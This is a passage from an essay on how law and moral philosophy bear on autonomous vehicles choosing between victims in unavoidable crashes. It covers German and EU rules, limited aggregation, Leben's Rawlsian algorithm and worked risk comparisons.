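The Commission's rules were only recommendations. In 2021 Germany added provisions on driverless cars to its Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* of 1909, and section 1e deals with unavoidable harm. In 2022 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* set the technical requirements for approving automated driving systems. The German act and the EU regulation both remain in force. Since the act was amended in May 2026, a vehicle can have approval under the EU regulation instead of a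 German permit.

| Text | Personal features | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics Commission, Rule 9 | No distinctions | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries "may be justifiable" |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | No weighting when lives are at risk on either side | No specific rule; the system must aim to avoid and reduce harm |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, Annex II | No weighting when lives are at risk on either side | No specific rule; the system must minimise risks to occupants and other road users |

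Neither law repeats the ban on offsetting. A manufacturer could argue that steering towards the smaller group reduces harm, as the German act requires, or minimises risk, as the EU regulation requires. But a car that brakes as hard as possible and never counts anyone could also fit the same wording. Kirchmair reads both texts as not addressing whether a car should protect the larger group.

EU and German law both limit counting when the car's passengers are among those at risk. The EU regulation forbids giving the protection of people outside the car lower priority than that of people inside it. Germany adopted a similar rule by decree in 2022, after a Mercedes representative had said the company's cars would put their occupants first. This protection is weaker than the last sentence of Rule 9. It forbids favouring passengers as such, but it doesn't clearly stop a car from sacrificing one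 pedestrian to save four passengers because there are more of them.

More recent changes haven't altered these clauses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for cars that park themselves, so that manufacturers could sell them without the earlier limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, but it didn't amend the annex that covers dilemmas.

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that their system is acceptably safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a parallel global regulation, listing testing, a safety case and monitoring of cars in use. The summary does not mention choosing between victims,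 but this is only weak evidence that the full text doesn't either, since a summary can leave out a clause. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that at least two rounds of amendments to the UN rules are planned, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Kirchmair and Paulo's assessment

Kirchmair thinks the German act is a poor model for other countries because its silence leaves decisions about life and death to manufacturers. An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 had also declined to offer a concrete solution and recommended involving the public instead. Kirchmair looks for an answer in the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. On his reading, the article neither prohibits nor requires counting, but the state's duty to protect life favours saving the larger group, because a random choice would lead to more deaths over time and the state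 would have to justify those as well.

Kirchmair keeps his view despite the hijacked plane case, because shooting down the plane would be a deliberate killing with a certain outcome, whereas crash software usually compares uncertain chances of injury and death. He finds some support in a European Court of Human Rights ruling about the Dubrovka Theatre in Moscow, where the authorities used gas against terrorists and endangered the hostages too. The court held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair concedes that the gas was also meant to save the hostages, whereas hitting a pedestrian to save others is not meant to save the pedestrian.

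Uncertainty is a better reason than the victims' anonymity to distinguish crash software from the plane, but it is a matter of degree. Kirchmair suggests that the duty to protect life might favour the larger group even when the people in the smaller one are almost certain to die. In that case, his proposal is hard to tell from offsetting, which most German legal scholars reject as a violation of human dignity. Eric Hilgendorf, who led the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm, suspects that the law can treat one life as equal to any number of lives only while such choices remain hypothetical.

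In a 2025 book, Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo limit when a car may decide by counting victims. *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of the book, describes their example of an empty car with failed brakes that is about to hit five pedestrians. The only way to stop it is to steer a small self-driving car with one passenger into its path. Kirchmair and Paulo consider this impermissible, although they would allow a car to turn away from a larger group and hit a smaller one. They admit that no explanation of the difference has convinced many philosophers.

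Hölzer replies that without such an explanation, policymakers might do better to stop treating redirection as an option. Thomson eventually gave up her view that a bystander may turn the trolley. Hölzer would make braking, rather than swerving, the default in a crash, and he criticises Kirchmair and Paulo for relying on idealised cases and on the car industry's promises about its technology. Lütge had similarly said that if a child appears in front of a car on a cliff road, programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car should brake as effectively as it can. A car that only brakes doesn't need to count anyone, but when braking isn't enough, it hits whoever is in front of it, even if that is the larger group.

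## What would a crash algorithm that respects limits on aggregation do?

Limited aggregation began as a theory about rescuers choosing whom to help. Whether it also applies to a crash depends on what the car does to the people in front of it.

### Rescue or killing

Foot's trolley driver, who will kill people on either track, may steer towards the smaller group. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, describes how Foot contrasts the driver with a surgeon who could kill one patient and give the organs to five others. The five will die of their illnesses if the surgeon does nothing, so he has only a duty to help them, which is weaker than his duty not to kill the one patient.

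If a car with failed brakes is like Foot's driver, it kills people whichever way it goes, and the arguments about rescue apply with little change. If staying on course merely lets the three people ahead die, swerving looks more like the surgeon's act. Kamm's programmed ambulance was closer to the surgeon's case, because its patients were already dying of something else. According to Nyholm, Kamm now sees important differences between the ambulance case and real self-driving cars.

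Woollard, in *The New Trolley Problem*, asks how the distinction between doing harm and allowing it applies when nobody is driving. If a car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver is too scared to swerve, he does harm even though he doesn't move, because we treat the car as an extension of his body. Nobody has quite that relationship to a driverless car, so Woollard thinks we may need new conventions about who, if anyone, counts as doing what the car does.

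She doesn't think people lose their protection against being run over in the meantime. Suppose a driverless car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in its path. The car must stop, even though the passenger will die. The simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm. By the same reasoning, a car that stays in its lane and runs over three people does harm to all three, which makes it like Foot's driver, who may turn. But Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that cars should not swerve if that puts other people at risk, even if diverting a trolley is permissible.

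Some crashes are closer to rescue. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A nearby self-driving car can brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. Keeling thinks the car is allowed to brake, because requiring it to intervene would be too demanding. Woollard asks for whom it would be too demanding. A human driver is often allowed to refuse to help because his body is his own, but an empty car has no body of its own in that sense. If killing the motorcyclist is permissible, which she leaves open, a society could require empty cars to minimise deaths as a condition of using the roads.

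Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm suggests that a car may not hit a motorcyclist to deflect its skid away from a larger group. As Keeling explains it, the principle can allow a death that results from the same event that saves the larger group, but not one that is merely a means to saving them. If a car swerves to avoid three people and hits a cyclist in the other lane, hitting the cyclist does nothing to save the three, who would be just as safe if the lane were empty. In the motorcyclist's case, the collision itself saves the group because the motorcyclist's body deflects the skid. So a car could count people when choosing which way to steer and still never ram anyone to protect a larger group.

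### Minimising relevant harms

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen adapts Voorhoeve's theory to crashes. Under his principle, Minimize Relevant Harms, a car should, other things equal, minimise the sum of morally relevant expected harms. An expected harm is a harm's severity multiplied by its probability. It is relevant only if the resulting claim passes Voorhoeve's test.

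In Kauppinen's example, a driver must either permanently damage a cyclist's arm or set off a rock slide that destroys a thousand parked cars without hurting anybody. The driver should set off the slide, because no car owner has a claim that can compete with the cyclist's. When the driver must hit either one innocent person or three, Kauppinen thinks the driver should "surely" steer towards the one, because all four have equally strong rights and hitting one person infringes fewer of them.

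He lets responsibility override this arithmetic. In a case he calls Reckless, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back from lunch. Kauppinen thinks she must not hit Sven, although the three students will probably die, because they chose to do something that they could have known was dangerous. He then replaces the students with three marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road. The runners could not have known about the danger, so he thinks the driver should steer towards the one pedestrian.

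A car would have to distinguish the students from the runners in a fraction of a second. Kauppinen, writing when test cars still missed stop signs, thought they could not do this, and suggested that humans might take over where collisions with other people are likely. A car that counts people but cannot tell the two groups apart would hit Sven.

Kauppinen also suggests that engineers could sort harms into five classes, from death down to damage to replaceable property. The car would first minimise the probability of death. It would consider serious disabilities only if the risk of death was negligible, and so on down the list. This proposal is stricter than Voorhoeve's theory, because under it no number of permanent disabilities can outweigh one death.

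### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben starts from John Rawls, who asked what rules people would agree to if they didn't know who in society they would turn out to be. Rawls's answer was maximin, and Leben applies it to each person's chance of surviving a crash. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through an example with one passenger and four pedestrians:

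1. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrians, and each has a 5 per cent chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1 per cent chance.
2. The worst-off person has a 5 per cent chance under the first option and a 1 per cent chance under the second.
3. The car chooses the option with the better minimum, so it hits the four pedestrians.

About 3.8 people die on average if the car does not swerve, compared with about one if it does. If the two survival figures were swapped, the car would swerve.

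People behind Rawls's veil would probably not agree to this. In the example, anyone not hit has a 99 per cent chance of survival, so someone equally likely to be any of the five people faces a 76 per cent risk of death if the car hits the pedestrians and a 21 per cent risk if it swerves. A Rawlsian may reply that people behind the veil have no basis for assuming equal chances. But Leben (2019) assumes equal chances in *Ethics for Robots* when he explains how to handle ties.

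The number of people on each side can affect the algorithm's choice only when outcomes tie. Suppose the car will certainly kill either five people or one. The worst outcome is death either way, so the options tie. In an earlier paper, Leben had the car ignore every tied value at once, so all six deaths dropped out and the car chose at random. In the book he uses a version called leximin, which removes only one tied value from each side. One death on each side cancels out, four deaths remain on the larger side, and the car spares the five.

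Leben changed his mind because the earlier rule ranked outcomes of (1, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 2) for three people equally, although the first is better for one of them and worse for nobody. He also cites Scanlon's tie-breaker argument, and leximin is in effect a procedure for applying it.

Leximin counts people only when their risks are exactly equal, however. If one person faces a 90 per cent risk of death and three others would each face 89 per cent, the algorithm sends the car into the three. Sensor estimates will rarely match, so a leximin car would hardly ever count people. Engineers could change this by rounding the risks into broad bands, and the wider the bands, the more often numbers would matter.

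Keeling objects on more practical grounds that a car may not know how many people are involved in a crash, let alone each person's chance of survival, and that driving software mostly learns from data instead of following explicit rules. He considers this objection decisive against Leben's algorithm. But missing information is at least as much a problem for adding up deaths, which requires a head count, as for maximin, which requires only the worst-off person's risk. On learning from data, Leben observes that engineers who train a system still have to choose what to treat as good and bad feedback, and that choice involves the same moral assumptions.

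### One crash under several rules

The rules lead to different choices when risks are unequal. Suppose option A gives one person a 0.9 risk of death, and option B gives three other people a 0.4 risk each. Nobody is to blame, and nobody faces any other harm.

| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | 0.9 | 1.2 | A |
| Maximin or leximin | Highest risk 0.9 | Highest risk 0.4 | B |
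| Limited aggregation, claims count if at least half as strong as the strongest | 0.9 | Each claim is below 0.45, so none counts | B |
| Limited aggregation, claims count if at least a third as strong | 0.9 | Each claim is above 0.3, so they add up to 1.2 | A |
| Minimise the chance that anyone dies | 0.9 | 0.78, if the three risks are independent | B |

So limited aggregation gives no answer until somebody sets the threshold, and the theory offers little help in choosing between a half and a third. Small errors in estimating risk can also change the car's choice near the threshold. With the threshold at a half, raising the risk to each of the three from 0.4 to 0.46 makes all their claims count at once, and the car switches to A.

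Kauppinen's sketch does not specify what the car should do in the last row of the table. Minimising "the probability of death" could mean minimising the expected number of deaths or the chance that anyone dies, and in this case the two readings lead to opposite choices.

The calculations for limited aggregation also assume that a smaller risk of death gives someone a weaker claim, which philosophers dispute. Those who accept this assumption argue that people have to decide before the crash, when each of the three can object only to a 0.4 risk of death. Opponents reply that whoever dies loses just as much, however unlikely the death was. If a claim's relevance depends only on how bad the harm would be, all four people's claims count because each is a claim against death. Probability then matters only when the claims are added up, and the car takes option A whatever the threshold.

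### Many bruises and a rare death

Most of the choices engineers make are less dramatic, such as how hard a car brakes when somebody might step off the kerb, or how much room it leaves a cyclist. Leben points out that these small differences add up over millions of journeys. He predicts that cars which minimise total harm would have fewer collisions overall, while cars which protect the worst-off person might have fewer fatal collisions. He suggests testing this in simulation.

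Suppose ten million people use a fleet of self-driving cars. Braking firmly instead of gently would save one life a year, but seat belts would bruise 15,000 other people. Suppose also that a death is as bad as 10,000 bruises.

| How harms are weighed | Gentle braking | Firm braking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 10,000 | 15,000 | Gentle |
| Limited aggregation, claims of the actual victims | One death | Bruises, all discarded | Firm |
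| Limited aggregation, expected harm, everyone shares both risks | 0.001 per person | 0.0015 per person | Gentle |
| Limited aggregation, expected harm, only one million pedestrians risk death and only the other nine million people risk bruises | 0.01 per pedestrian | 0.0017 per passenger, discarded | Firm |

The first two rows repeat the disagreement about lives and headaches, but in the third, more surprisingly, limited aggregation gives the same result as adding everything up if it discounts claims by risk. When everybody shares both risks equally, gentle braking is better for each person in advance, so nobody has a reason to object to it. The two views disagree again only if the risk of death falls on a particular group, such as pedestrians who never ride in these cars.

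Judging by the actual victims avoids this result but makes ordinary driving hard to justify. If no number of bruises can outweigh a death, presumably no number of late arrivals can either, and a car that followed this rule strictly would have to drive very slowly everywhere. Kauppinen notes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's point that ordinary driving also involves values such as efficiency and environmental impact, which may have to be traded against safety. Anyone who accepts normal traffic speeds either already allows many small benefits to outweigh a few deaths or thinks that small risks give people only weak claims.

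### What engineers have built

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022; published in a journal in 2023) describes software from the Technical University of Munich that uses weights like these. The planner estimates the risk that each possible path imposes on each road user. It then combines several principles, including minimising overall risk, giving priority to the worst-off and treating people equally, as weighted terms in one score. Poszler said in a press release on Presseportal that traditional ethical theories had reached a dead end, because many traffic situations leave no option that satisfies every principle. Geisslinger developed the work into a doctoral dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), and Leben was one of the examiners.

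A simplified version of such a mixture scores each option using only the total risk and the worst-off person's risk. In the crash with one person at 0.9 and three at 0.4, the car chooses B if the worst-off person's risk gets more than three eighths of the weight, and A if it gets less. This score may be a compromise between summing and maximin, but it isn't limited aggregation, because enough bruises will still outweigh a death as long as the total has any weight. Giving each term half the weight only raises the number of bruises required from 10,000 to about 20,000. To respect a limit on aggregation, the software would have to discard small harms before adding anything up.

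Carmakers have said much less about their own weights, and their best-known statements are old. According to Leben, the Mercedes manager who spoke in 2016 of saving the person in the car first also said that 99 per cent of the engineering work went into preventing such situations. The principal engineer of Google's project said the same year that its cars had never encountered a moral dilemma. An undated post on LexBlog says Google's car gives priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then fixed objects. This ranking covers the types of things the car might hit but not the number of people at risk.

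### Do real cars face these choices?

Many engineers and some philosophers think crash dilemmas are a distraction. Himmelreich argues that a car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the dilemma, and that one going too fast to avoid it probably lacks the control to choose. The *LexBlog* post adds that a car can never predict with certainty which collision will be fatal, so it can only look for the least dangerous manoeuvre.

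Keeling thinks such cases could occur, for example when a bus swerves into a car's lane on a narrow bridge. But he argues that trolley cases would be relevant even if they never occurred. We can learn a good deal about real gases from the ideal gas law, even though no real gas consists of particles without size that collide perfectly. Trolley cases similarly isolate one moral consideration at a time. The surgeon's case, for instance, is evidence against the claim that a car's only goal should be to minimise harm, whether or not any car ever faces something similar.

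Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected that reasoning about risks is categorically different from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard formula for expected utility, Σ cr(ωᵢ) · *u*(*x*ᵢ), which multiplies the value *u* of each possible outcome by the car's degree of confidence *cr* that it will happen, and adds up the results. Keeling argues that trolley cases help to settle what belongs in *u*, and that there is no point in bringing in probabilities to calculate expected value before deciding what is valuable.

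This works well for a car that adds up all harms, because the value of an outcome stays the same whatever its probability. It works less well for limited aggregation. If a small risk makes for a weak claim, the probabilities help to determine whose claims count, and we can't work out where to draw that line from cases in which every death is certain. In the braking example, the engineers have to pick a setting even if none of their cars ever has to choose between two groups of people.
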